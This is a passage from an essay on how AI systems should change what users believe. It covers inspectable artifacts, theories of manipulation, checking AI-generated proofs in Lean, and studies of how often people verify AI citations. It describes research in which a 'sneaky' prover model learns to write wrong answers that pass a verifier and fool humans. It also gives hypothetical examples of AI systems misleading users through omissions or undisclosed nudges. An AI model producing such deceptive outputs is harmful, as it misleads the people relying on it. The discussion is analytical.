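# Inspectable Artifacts and Direct Belief Change: How AI Systems Should Influence What Users Believe

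## The proposed norm and its terms

People ask AI systems about medicine, law, politics and household money, and the answers change what they believe. Under the proposed norm, AI systems should change beliefs only by giving people things they can examine, cite and reject, and never by bypassing their scrutiny. A table with sources would satisfy the norm, but altering someone's memory would violate it even if the resulting belief were correct, because the norm concerns how beliefs are changed, not whether they are true.

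This norm has no founding document and no settled name. Its parts come from philosophers who work on testimony, autonomy and manipulation, researchers who measure how well chatbots persuade, and AI developers who write down the values they want their models to have. These groups often use the same words in different senses, so some terms need defining first.

An artifact is a lasting product, such as a document, table, program or proof, that exists apart from the conversation that produced it. It is inspectable if the person it should inform can examine it, cite it to others and reject it. Many people cannot inspect many artifacts. Someone who cannot read code, for example, cannot inspect a long program. Direct belief change is a change in belief that happens without the person weighing anything offered as a reason for it. A process bypasses a person when it affects a belief without responding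 to that person's own assessment of reasons. A rough test is whether the belief would have changed even if the person had thought the reasons were bad.

### One claim, five routes

Suppose a town is planning a flood barrier, and a resident comes to believe, through an AI system, that the barrier will pay for itself.

The system might give her a spreadsheet that compares the cost of building with the flood damage avoided and lists a source beside each entry. She can change an assumption she doubts and see how the result changes. She can also send the file to an engineer or delete it.

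Alternatively, she might ask the system whether the barrier will pay for itself and be told only that it will. She then has no reasoning to inspect and can only judge how far to trust the system, and theories of testimony differ on how much that trust can justify. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) distinguishes belief delegation from belief offloading. In delegation, a person hands over the research but keeps the final say, as when someone asks for the arguments for and against a policy. In offloading, the person adopts the system's conclusion, as when someone accepts its advice about which store to shop at. Offloaded beliefs can also lead to others. A resident who has taken the barrier's finances on trust may go on to conclude that the councillors who oppose it are bad with money, without noticing that this second belief rests on the first. The spreadsheet suits delegation,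 while the bare answer makes offloading easy, though she could still treat it as one opinion among several.

In a long argument, the system lays out considerations, answers the user's objections and keeps going until she agrees. She gets reasons and can respond, but unless the argument comes with sources and she keeps a copy, she has little to check afterwards at her own pace.

In another case, she asks for help writing to the council about the construction schedule, and the draft begins, "Since the flood barrier will pay for itself..." She reads it for tone, sends it, and a month later takes the claim for granted. This case is awkward for anyone who trusts artifacts, because the letter is one. She could have struck out the clause, but nothing in the letter supports the claim, and she was only checking the tone.

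The last case is a hypothetical technique that implants a memory, so that she remembers an engineer's favourable report that she never read. She would find that she already held the belief and had apparent evidence for it. If she doubted the belief, she would check it against the false memory and be reassured.

### How strict the norm could be

The norm comes in a strict, a default and a minimal version, and they give different verdicts on the resident's case.

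The strict version of the norm allows AI systems to influence users' beliefs only through inspectable artifacts. It permits the spreadsheet but rules out the bare answer, even if it is true, and the argument, even if it is good.

The default version requires an artifact for consequential claims and lets the system simply state other claims. The resident should get the spreadsheet if she sits on the council that votes on the funding, but an answer is enough if she is just curious. That seems closer to how people treat a knowledgeable colleague. It also depends heavily on what counts as "consequential", and the system often cannot know what a user will do with an answer.

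The minimal version drops the requirement for artifacts and forbids only bypassing, whatever form the influence takes. It permits the spreadsheet, the argument and an honest bare answer, but forbids the implanted memory. It closely resembles the right against mental interference that the philosopher Thomas Douglas defends. Whether it permits the letter depends on how one interprets "bypassing".

The three versions rest on different ideas of epistemic autonomy, which means governing one's own beliefs. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a collection on the subject, Matheson and Lougheed describe a wide range of accounts. At one end is an ideal that Elizabeth Fricker describes but does not endorse, in which the autonomous person "takes no one else's word for anything". John Hardwig objects that anyone who lived this way would have beliefs that were "uninformed, unreliable, crude, untested",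 because no one has the time or ability to work everything out alone. Matheson, in *The Virtue of Epistemic Autonomy*, calls a person who tries to do so the Maverick, and considers this a bad way of thinking for oneself. At the other end, Robert Roberts and Jay Wood hold that autonomy includes using other people's guidance well. Between these views, T. M. Scanlon holds that an autonomous person may rely on someone else's judgment, but must be ready to give independent reasons for thinking that judgment likely to be right, and must weigh it against contrary evidence.

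The strict version draws its appeal from the ideal that Fricker describes, so Hardwig's objection to that ideal counts against it too. It also can't achieve the ideal, because the resident must at some point take the word of the sources in her spreadsheet. Scanlon's condition fits better with the default and minimal versions, since it makes a bare answer acceptable to the extent that she has grounds for trusting the system that gave it. Some philosophers would also vary the standard by subject. Many accept deferring to an archaeologist on the age of a pot but are reluctant to take moral beliefs on someone's say-so. On that view, the resident could more readily defer to the system on the sum for the barrier than on whether the town ought to spend its money this way.

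No version of the norm handles influences that entrench existing beliefs well. Coeckelbergh (2025), in *AI and Epistemic Agency*, is concerned with people's control over forming and revising their beliefs, and separates deliberate manipulation from unintended influence. The example is Claire, who grew up among racists and might now change her mind. A propagandist could target her, but her feeds could also leave out other voices or keep showing her a statistical correlation that seems to support what she already thinks. Such feeds make an old belief harder to give up, and a norm about how systems *change* beliefs hardly applies to them.

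### The nearest public statements

The closest short formulation of the norm comes from Felix Simon, an Oxford academic who studies the social effects of AI. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) describes persuasion as changing people's minds by "giving them reasons they can inspect (and of course reject)", whereas manipulation "forgoes that process by deceiving people". Simon uses this definition in an argument about how much AI persuasion will matter in practice and does not propose a rule for AI systems. A good spoken argument also gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, so the distinction supports the minimal version of the norm more than the strict one.

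Persuasion in this narrow sense means changing a person's mind by offering reasons. Galley's *The Ethics of Persuasion* (2026) adds that the attempt must be deliberate. If I happen to mention why the sun rises in the east, and you had thought it rose in the west, I have influenced you without persuading you. Galley also requires that the target change their mind because of the reasons and not, say, to please the speaker. Pictures can count as reasons when both people understand why one is showing them to the other.

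Many AI researchers use "persuasion" more broadly. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines persuasion as any influence aimed at changing belief or behaviour, and manipulation as the part of it that deliberately circumvents or degrades a person's capacity to reason. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that experts often contrast manipulation with "rational persuasion", which works by honest argument and leaves people with beliefs they authentically endorse. It also says that experts have trouble distinguishing harmful manipulation from legitimate influence. A measured "persuasive effect" may therefore include influence that Simon would call manipulation.

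The appendix of a machine-learning paper, *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, states the norm's content more fully. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) wanted to give language models their values from the start of training instead of adding them at the end. They wrote a "value constitution", had a model write short first-person reflections based on it, and inserted these into about a tenth of the training documents. Under the heading of non-manipulation, the constitution limits influence to legitimate means: evidence, demonstration and well-reasoned argument. It rules out exploiting cognitive biases and using dark patterns, which are interface designs that steer users against their interests. The entry on epistemic autonomy favours presenting several perspectives and encouraging independent verification. It condemns propaganda, epistemic paternalism and "undisclosed nudging toward conclusions",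 a phrase that fits the drafted letter rather well. A separate entry on non-deception covers false impressions created by technically true statements.

Models trained on the reflections from the start chose the option that complied with the constitution more often than models trained on them only near the end. The test used multiple-choice scenarios and covered the whole constitution, so it is weak evidence about how such a model would treat a user's beliefs in conversation.

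Minder and colleagues drew closely on Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character the company wants its Claude models to have. Anthropic defines manipulation as influencing people through "illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency", which matches the minimal version almost word for word. It permits appeals to emotion and self-interest when these are accurate and relevant. It also wants Claude to be wary of promoting its own views, because a system talking with so many people at once could shift a whole society's opinions in a way no individual could.

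Neither text requires an artifact, though Anthropic does say that Claude should not produce deceptive ones. Its honesty rules apply to sincere assertions and exempt "performative" ones, which both sides know are not the speaker's own view, such as a persuasive essay written on request. A letter in the resident's voice looks performative, but she never asked for the claim about the barrier, and she may not know that it came from the system rather than from something she had told it.

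### What counts as manipulation

A working definition of manipulation is influence that works by deceiving or pressuring a person or by bypassing their reasoning. Philosophers dispute what, if anything, these methods have in common. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018; last revised March 2026) reviews the main proposals.

Some define manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, such as a subliminal "Drink Coke" message, imagined to work as popular legend claims. Taken literally, this definition excludes guilt trips and nagging, because their victims still deliberate. If it is broadened to cover every non-rational influence, it includes a graphic warning about smoking and a smart outfit at a job interview. Others say the influence must be hidden. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), on exposing manipulative tactics in language models, also stresses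 covert operation. But Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, points out that an estate agent who uses the smell of fresh cookies at a house viewing is still manipulating buyers even if they know exactly why the smell is there.

The trickery account instead defines manipulation as trying to give someone beliefs or emotions that fall short of what they should be. Iago, for example, leads Othello into false beliefs, unwarranted suspicion and misplaced jealousy. The account explains a great deal, but it doesn't cover a teenager who nags for a new phone, because the teenager isn't tricking anybody.

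The pressure account fits nagging best. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who makes it clear that he or she will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient is still unconvinced but takes it to stay on good terms with the doctor. Most philosophers who write about pressure treat it as one form of manipulation among others.

Klenk's own proposal is that manipulators are careless, or "indifferent", about reasons. They want an effect, and they don't choose their means in order to show the other person what reasons there are. This describes both a recommender system that displays whatever holds attention and a fraudster who would have been honest if honesty had worked. The account doesn't require an intention to mislead, so it can apply to AI systems even if they have no intentions. Klenk concedes that every generative AI system might then count as manipulative by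 nature, which would not help us tell good uses from bad.

What the norm forbids depends on how bypassing is defined. Klenk observes that if it means skipping conscious deliberation, then ordinary testimony is also bypassing, because people often accept it at face value from a source they consider credible. The minimal version would then prohibit many bare answers and become more like the strict one. Defining bypassing as a lack of responsiveness to reasons avoids this. If the resident would stop believing the system on learning that it had been wrong about other barriers, her trust is responsive to reasons, so the system has not bypassed her.

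The pressure account supports the opposite conclusion. The doctor's patient takes the drug without being convinced, so the pressure changed an action. A norm about belief would not cover this case, nor would it prohibit a chatbot from acting upset until the resident signed a petition.

The hardest case is a spreadsheet in which every entry is accurate and every source real, but the system has left out the one study that found the barrier would lose money. The resident examines the file, reasons soundly from it and reaches the conclusion, so the method depended on her reasoning rather than bypassing it. On the trickery account, this is objectionable if someone meant to mislead her. If no one did, and the system had merely learned in training that one-sided tables win agreement, it is objectionable only on the carelessness account. Klenk suggests detecting such indifference by comparing what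 the system produced with what it would have produced if its aim had been to reveal reasons. Here the difference would be the missing study. The resident cannot make that comparison from the file alone, because nothing in it shows that a study is missing.

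## What makes an artifact inspectable

The spreadsheet with the missing study misled the resident even though she could examine, cite and reject it. Each of these operations depends on both the file and its reader, and catches some faults but misses others.

### The sum in the spreadsheet

Examining an artifact requires visible steps and a check that the reader can afford. Suppose the flood-barrier file is short. The town pays $40m at the start to build the barrier, which then prevents $3m of flood damage a year for 30 years. Those savings add up to $90m, but money saved decades from now is worth less than money saved next year, so the spreadsheet discounts future savings at 4% a year. At that rate, a saving of $1 a year for 30 years is worth $17.29 today:

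(1 − 1.04⁻³⁰) ÷ 0.04 = 17.29

Accountants call this number the annuity factor. Multiplying it by $3m gives a benefit of $51.9m, which is $11.9m more than the barrier costs.

The resident can check all of this with a calculator. She can also divide $40m by 17.29 to find that the barrier breaks even at a yearly saving of $2.31m. This is useful because she probably has no opinion on whether floods cost the town exactly $3m a year, but she may know someone who can tell her whether they cost more than $2.31m. She can test the discount rate in the same way, and will find that the barrier pays for itself at any rate below about 6.3%.

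She can verify the arithmetic in this small file herself, but the main estimate, $3m, is harder to check. It presumably comes from a model of river levels and property values, which she can't rerun. She can follow the link to see whether the source gives that figure, but beyond that she depends on whoever built the model.

Now suppose that the barrier also needs $0.8m of maintenance a year, and the file leaves this out.

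| | File as delivered | With maintenance |
|---|---|---|
| Construction cost | $40.0m | $40.0m |
| Damage avoided each year | $3.0m | $3.0m |
| Maintenance each year | not listed | $0.8m |
| Net saving each year | $3.0m | $2.2m |
| Value today of 30 years' savings | $51.9m | $38.0m |
| Gain or loss | +$11.9m | −$2.0m |

The conclusion reverses, even though every line in the original file was true and every multiplication was correct. If someone left the cost out on purpose, they were paltering, which means misleading a person with true statements. Even if she checks the lines one by one, she will not find the omission.

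She can, however, work out how large an omitted cost would have to be to change the result. The yearly saving exceeds the break-even point by $0.69m, so any omitted yearly cost larger than that turns the gain into a loss. That is about 1.7% of the construction cost. Upkeep might come to that much, but she can only check this if she thinks of upkeep. A list of the usual costs of flood barriers, or the accounts of another town that built one, would help her more than spending another hour on the formulas.

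### Citing and rejecting

People can cite an artifact only if its text stays the same and it has some provenance, a record of where its claims came from. If the resident sends the council a link and the system then regenerates the file with new numbers, she and the councillors will be arguing about different documents.

An advisory group on mathematics and AI surveyed the profession, received over 600 replies, and published *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026). The group asks AI companies to deposit their results in repositories that no AI company controls, where each result has a permanent identifier and later changes are recorded. Companies should also publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of its reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost. When they release many results at once, they should explain how they chose the problems and how many comparable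 ones the models failed to solve, because a list of successes alone is incomplete.

OpenAI consulted the group before releasing, on October 6, 2026, 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with results on 372 open problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the manuscripts are in a GitHub repository with protocols for revisions and citations, and that the company is exploring community-hosted repositories. OpenAI also published statistics on the problems attempted, which numbered about 4,000 according to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer's *On mass-produced math* (2026). But they found that only ten of the proofs came with the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts. Anyone can cite the manuscripts, but for most of them nobody outside OpenAI can see how the model arrived at the proof.

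The spreadsheet's provenance would include a source for each entry, the date, the system that made the file and what the user asked for. The request matters because a councillor should read a file made in response to "show that the barrier pays for itself" differently from one made in response to "does the barrier pay for itself?", though the two might be equally tidy.

Readers can reject an artifact most easily when they can refuse one part and keep the rest. The resident can overwrite the $3m and keep the construction cost. It also helps to know which other parts depend on the rejected one. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing them because of a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. Because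 OpenAI could trace that dependence, it could withdraw only those three.

Refusing to agree should also carry no penalty. A planning website that accepted the resident's comments only after she ticked "I agree with the estimate" would fail this condition, however good its spreadsheet was. A more common penalty is extra work. If the file were a PDF instead of a live spreadsheet, she would have to rebuild the calculation to see how her objection changes the result, and she may decide that the estimate is good enough.

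### A text that cannot answer

Karl Popper's *Objective Knowledge* (1972) gives the classic argument for putting ideas into a lasting public form. A belief that stays in someone's head is hard to criticise, even for the person who holds it. Once that person puts it into words, it becomes an object separate from them. Other people can then look for contradictions in it, test it, and discard it if it is bad, without harming the person who believed it. Popper thought this was how knowledge grows, and held that such objects count as knowledge even if no person wrote them. One of his examples is a set of logarithm tables that a computer prints and nobody may ever consult, which still counts as knowledge because somebody could read and understand it.

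This is a reason to follow the norm and prefer artifacts to conversations that leave no record. A published transcript of an argument is just as open to criticism as a spreadsheet, so this is not a reason to prefer spreadsheets to other lasting records.

Plato's *Phaedrus* contains the best-known objection to relying on writing. Socrates compares written words to painted figures, which look alive but stay silent when someone questions them. He adds that every reader gets the same words, whether or not they are equipped to understand them, and that a text needs its author to defend it when a reader misuses it. He also tells of an Egyptian king who feared that writing would make students seem wise when they had only read a lot without instruction. The resident's file has the weakness Socrates describes, since it can't answer her if she has a question about maintenance.

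An AI system can provide both a document and a conversation about it, which seems to satisfy both philosophers. When the user asks about upkeep, the system tells her that it costs $0.8m a year. This improves on the file alone, but the new figure is only in the chat, so the engineer who receives the file still sees a gain of $11.9m. The system might also have replied fluently that upkeep is negligible. She would then have a bare answer again, and the spreadsheet would make it seem more authoritative. Socrates wanted texts to have a defender who understood the subject, and a system that will defend any text a user gives it doesn't meet that requirement.

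A rule from the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC) would help. For its 2027 meeting, the conference requires authors to submit a video of 20 to 30 minutes with each paper. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, authors should explain the problem, the main ideas of the proof and the difficulties they overcame. They may not use the video to make new claims, correct an error or supply a missing proof, because the paper must contain everything reviewers need to evaluate it.

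In the flood barrier case, the rule would let the system explain the file to the resident for as long as she liked. If anything that affected the conclusion came up, such as the maintenance cost, the system would have to add it to the file as a recorded change, where both she and the engineer could see it.

### What a proof checker certifies

Computer-checked mathematics is the closest thing to an artifact that a stranger can verify completely. Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs so precisely that a computer can confirm that each step follows from earlier ones. About 45% of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts came with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for mathematicians learning Lean. Leech and colleagues counted a complete Lean certificate for 42% of the results. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an index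 of part of the release, marks the results with Lean code and quotes OpenAI's warning that some of the others "could have issues".

When Lean accepts a proof, it certifies that one exact formal statement follows from the definitions and axioms. The reader doesn't have to trust anyone about the steps in between, but still has to check that the formal statement matches the paper's intended claim.

Xena illustrates this with a short piece of code that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. It states that for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, with *n* at least 3, *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ*. This is false in Lean, where the natural numbers include zero, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed but would reject any attempted proof of it.

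A mathematician who knows Lean would notice that slip at once, but other statements take far more reading. Stating the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry that was open when the code was submitted, takes over 10,000 lines beyond Lean's standard library. The AI company Axiom announced a verified proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem with one of the longest proofs in mathematics. The definitions that the theorem's statement depends on take up about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code, and the Xena post's writer had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate of them.

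Xena considers the fact that Axiom's system proved the theorem to be by far the best evidence that Axiom stated it correctly. This is reasonable, because a wrong definition often makes a theorem false and therefore unprovable, as the zeros do in the Fermat example. But a wrong definition can also make a theorem easier to prove than the real one, and then a successful proof would not be evidence that the statement is correct.

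Some gaps between a paper and its code are much easier to see. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did. One manuscript claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. Someone who knew only that the manuscript came with Lean code would think the proof had a stronger guarantee than it has.

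*Adversarial Social Epistemology for Assemblies of Humans and Large Language Models* (Moldoveanu and Baum, 2026) describes how people can deliberately exploit this kind of trust. Public claims rest on chains of testimony, inference and official certification, and someone who stands to gain can make a chain hard to audit while still benefiting from the confidence it inspires. Citations beside the entries in a spreadsheet could be used the same way if nobody opens them.

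Someone must also run the check. After Anthropic's AI produced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem with 13 million lines of Lean, the company asked the person who wrote the Xena post to examine it. The reviewer's own computer ran out of memory. The code compiled only on a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, which Anthropic provided, so the outside check depended on the company whose work was being checked. Sceptics add that Lean has had a soundness bug, the kind of flaw that can let a false proof through.

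In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) reports that mathematicians can now use AI to formally verify their own papers, and gives instructions for anyone with a subscription to a leading model. Checking the steps of a proof is therefore quickly becoming easier. Checking the formal statement still takes a person who knows what the theorem should say, and that work has been slower. Four days after OpenAI's release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. In mid-November, Xena noted that many of the papers had still not had all the recommended tests, but saw no reason to think that any would fail.

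### Correct but not understood

A person can be sure that a theorem is true without knowing why. In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can "blow up" in finite time. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) write that the Lean version leaves little doubt that the proof is correct, but they call the written proof "mostly incomprehensible". They also found most of the write-ups in the October release impenetrable, and say that many diverge from their formal versions.

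They argue that a formal proof is worth little if nobody uses it. They describe a group that was formalizing a result about packing spheres in eight dimensions when an AI company produced its own code. The group tried to clean up that code, decided it wasn't worth the effort, and wrote a new version with AI's help. They praise OpenAI's work on the unit distance conjecture, a problem in geometry, and Anthropic's on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, because other mathematicians understood those results and built on them.

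It isn't obvious that a norm about belief should require people to understand a proof. If Lean accepts the proof and the formal statement matches the intended theorem, a person has excellent grounds for believing the theorem. Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, would reply that these grounds fall short of knowledge, because knowledge requires reasons that the person understands, not just a source that is usually right. On this account, language models offer reliability at most, and the more reliable they are, the less incentive people have to understand anything for themselves.

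This is too demanding as a general standard, because it implies that a builder who uses Pythagoras' theorem but can't justify it doesn't know that it is true. But Hila holds that people have to meet the standard only in their own areas of competence, and accepts that when they lack reasons of their own, they should assess how reliable the source is. This version of the standard is close to what mathematicians now ask of each other.

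STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says the conference requires videos because AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problems. The organisers worry about conference talks by people who can't answer basic questions about their own work. One of the authors must appear in the video and give the talk, though AI may help with the slides. Reviewers don't have to watch it, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. Authors must also name themselves on their submissions, which STOC posts publicly, and may submit at most five. The organisers call these policies an experiment. They had expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, up from about 800 in each of the previous two years, and STOC now lists 1,665.

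Thirty-two mathematicians who met at Harvard in October 2026 reached a similar position. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) says that a paper's authors should generally understand it together "at a granular level" and take responsibility for its claims, even if it has been checked formally or by AI.

These duties apply to authors, not to a resident who only wants to know about the barrier. But the rules depend on every document having a human author who can answer for it, and a spreadsheet from an AI system may not have one. When she sends the spreadsheet to the council as evidence, she is the closest it has to an author, and the councillors could fairly expect her to explain where the 17.29 comes from.

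### Training models to write checkable answers

How easy an answer is to check depends partly on how developers train the model. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner and Chen, 2024), an OpenAI study using grade-school maths problems, found that a model's written solutions could become harder to follow when training rewarded it only for correct answers. The paper uses "legibility" to mean reasoning that is clear and easy to check.

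Their remedy was a game between models, adapted from a proposal by Anil and colleagues. A small model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution is correct. A larger one, the prover, plays two roles. In the "helpful" role it learns to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and in the "sneaky" role it learns to write incorrect ones that the verifier also accepts. The verifier then trains on these solutions, and the cycle repeats. The idea is that if a weak model can reliably tell good solutions from bad ones, a person may be able to do so too.

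This turned out to be partly right. As training against a small verifier went on, people became more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions but less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's, whose mistakes became harder to catch. A solution that looks easy to check may therefore still come from a sneaky prover.

The method also reduced accuracy. The model trained for legibility solved 60% of the problems, while one trained only to be correct solved 80%. The researchers called this gap the "legibility tax". A developer would be reluctant to accept that loss, and a user might reasonably prefer the more accurate model. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) avoids this trade-off by dividing the work between two models. One solves the problem, and the other learns to translate the solution into a form that a weaker verifier can check. The paper includes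 a proof that the game's equilibria, the points where no player gains by changing strategy, are exactly the translators that are both faithful and checkable. In the paper's experiments, this approach eliminated the legibility tax.

The division suits the norm well, because an artifact does not have to record how the system thought. The spreadsheet can be a translation of a different calculation, provided that its numbers support the conclusion. But such a translation is not evidence of what led the system to its answer. Even without a translator, written reasoning may not be evidence of that. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) argues that rewarding a model for correct answers does not ensure that others can verify its reasoning, or that the reasoning affects the answer. One of its tests has a separate model predict the answer from the question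 and the reasoning.

Another approach focuses on the errors that remain after training. *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?* (2026) studies models that answer questions about images. The researchers observed that a model can improve at its task without its remaining errors becoming easier to notice. They assembled 2,728 examples and used human judgments to separate obvious errors from elusive ones. They then trained a model with larger penalties for wrong answers on the kinds of question where people had been worse at spotting mistakes, adjusting the penalties automatically to keep the total risk within a set budget. In a blinded study, people found the resulting model's errors easier to detect. This may be more useful than a small gain in accuracy to someone who will check only briefly.

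These methods depend on knowing which answers are wrong. A maths problem has an answer key, and an image shows whether it contains the dog mentioned in the caption. There is no answer key for the flood barrier, and the town will not find out how much damage it prevented until decades after the vote. People could still score the spreadsheet on how easy its steps are to follow, but the version that leaves out maintenance would score slightly higher because it is one line shorter.

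## Whether people check what they are given

A spreadsheet protects the resident only if she or someone else inspects it. Researchers have found that people rarely open the sources cited in AI answers, and that many of these sources do not support the claims beside them.

### How often people open the sources

In the Pew Research Center study *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) analysed the web browsing of 900 US adults during March 2025, which included 91,121 visits to Google search pages. About 18% of their searches produced an AI Overview, the AI-written summary that Google puts above its results. On pages with a summary, people clicked one of its cited sources in 1% of visits and an ordinary result in 8%. On pages without one, they clicked a result in 15%.

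The summaries may not have caused this difference, since the searches that trigger them may be ones that a sentence or two can answer. But the gap remained when the researchers controlled for the length and wording of the search, and a randomised field trial by Agarwal and Sen found that the summaries cut clicks on ordinary results by 38% and left users no more satisfied (cited in Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026, *Measuring Google AI Overviews*).

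People can also check an answer without using its links. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) used a browser extension to record the pages that participants opened while answering six hard factual questions, such as which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. A chatbot displayed an answer to each question, with working links, and half the answers were wrong. A button beside the chatbot opened a Google search. Of the 199 participants, 82 looked at web pages other than AI tools for all six questions, and 63 did so for none. Pages the chatbot linked to made up only 1% of the pages participants visited.

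Participants were not detectably more likely to check the chatbot's answers when it was wrong, although the norm would work best if people checked wrong answers most carefully. They looked at outside pages more often if they thought the question was too hard for a chatbot, and much less often if they trusted chatbots in general. The researchers measured trust at the end, so participants who had caught the chatbot in a mistake may have reported less trust as a result.

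A much smaller study, *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026), explicitly asked 12 undergraduates to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI assistants. Even with the assistant whose references drew the most attention, the students hovered over about 22% of the references and clicked about 12%. Their satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5. Twelve students are too few for precise rates, but they clicked strikingly little for people whose task was to evaluate the answers.

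### Whether the sources support the answers

Estimates of how often a cited source supports the claim beside it vary widely, and Xu and colleagues' study is at the high end. They ran 55,393 trending searches in spring 2026 and split the resulting summaries into 98,020 claims. The cited pages failed to support 11.0% of them. Of all the claims, about 4% conflicted with the cited page, and about 7% did not appear in the text the researchers could retrieve.

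The results were much worse for health questions. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) put 3,611 of them to Google in September 2026 and estimated that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the cited statements. Another fifth of all statements were factual claims with no citation. In one example, the summary told a parent whose child had bumped their head to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended.

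Harder questions seem to produce worse citations. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) tested three models on unsolved questions in biomedical research. Nearly all the papers they cited existed, but the cited paper fully supported the claim only 37.4% of the time. *DeepTRACE* (2025), an older audit of AI search and research tools, found that citations were accurate 40% to 80% of the time, and that tools with long lists of links often left many of them uncited.

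| Study | Material | Share that the sources supported |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Claims in Google's summaries for trending searches | 89.0% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Cited statements in Google's summaries for health questions | 56.7% |
| *OpenBioRQ* | Citations on unsolved biomedical questions | 37.4% fully, 46.7% partly |
| *DeepTRACE* | Citations from AI search and research tools | 40–80% |

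These figures aren't directly comparable, because the researchers divided answers up differently and mostly used other models to judge support. Agnoli and colleagues' classifier agreed with human coders on 81% of a sample and tended to be too strict, so they corrected their estimate for this.

Citations can also leave out sources that an answer relied on. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that some claims were based on pages the assistant had retrieved but never cited. A reader who checked only the cited sources would find no support for such a claim, even though an uncited page supported it.

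A web page can fully support the statement that cites it and still be wrong. Agnoli and colleagues scored the health summaries against criteria written by physicians and found that accuracy was unrelated to how well the cited pages supported the statements. A patient who confirmed every citation would have learned little about whether the advice was good. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, participants who visited more ordinary web pages were also no more accurate, though the researchers chose the questions because web pages disagree or mislead on them.

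### Whether citations raise trust

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 303 people in March 2024. Each participant asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each answer came with zero, one or five citations. Some participants got relevant citations, while others got citations the researchers had taken at random from earlier participants' questions.

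People trusted answers more when they had citations, and one citation raised trust as much as five. According to the abstract, even random citations raised trust, but the detailed results are less clear. Random citations earned less trust than relevant ones. A direct comparison with uncited answers found no significant difference in trust, though it covered only cases where participants had looked at the random citations.

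The researchers found the relevant citations by searching Google for pages related to answers the chatbot had already written. These citations made participants trust the answers more, even though the pages had played no part in producing them. Participants could see a page's address by hovering over a number, and did so for 9.77% of the cited answers. Those who looked reported less trust, perhaps because sceptical people check more or because what they saw put them off.

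*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) compared six chatbots on news questions and found that the ones that cited sources more often were not more accurate. A system could therefore gain undeserved trust by adding citations to everything, and few of its users would find out.

### The earlier hope for explanations

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues found that when an AI system explained its advice, people were more likely to accept it whether it was right or wrong. Many researchers had hoped that explanations would help people accept the good advice and reject the bad.

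*In Search of Verifiability* (Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps people make better decisions only if it makes the answer easier to verify. Suppose a system claims that a maze has a way out on the left. If it draws the route, a person can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. If it highlights the parts of the maze that most influenced its answer, the person learns something about the system but still has to solve the maze to check the answer.

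The formulas in the resident's spreadsheet pass this test. A note saying the $3m comes from "a detailed hydrological model" would fail it, because it would reassure her without helping her check the figure.

Breaking an answer into steps doesn't guarantee that people will check it. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with AI answers, half of them wrong. Participants accepted about half of the wrong answers. One group saw each answer as supporting and opposing arguments, each with its own confidence score, which looks like the kind of inspectable answer the norm recommends. That group opened links and searched the web less than people who saw the plain answer, and was no more accurate. The model that wrote the answers also produced the scores, so people may have felt they had examined an answer when they had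 only read more of the system's output.

### When a check pays

People may have good reason not to check. The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. Let *p* be the chance that an answer is wrong, *d* the chance that a check finds the error, *L* the loss from acting on it and *c* the cost of checking. Someone who doesn't check loses *p* × *L* on average. Someone who does check pays *c*, and still loses (1 − *d*) × *p* × *L* on average because some errors slip through. Checking therefore pays when

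*d* × *p* × *L* > *c*

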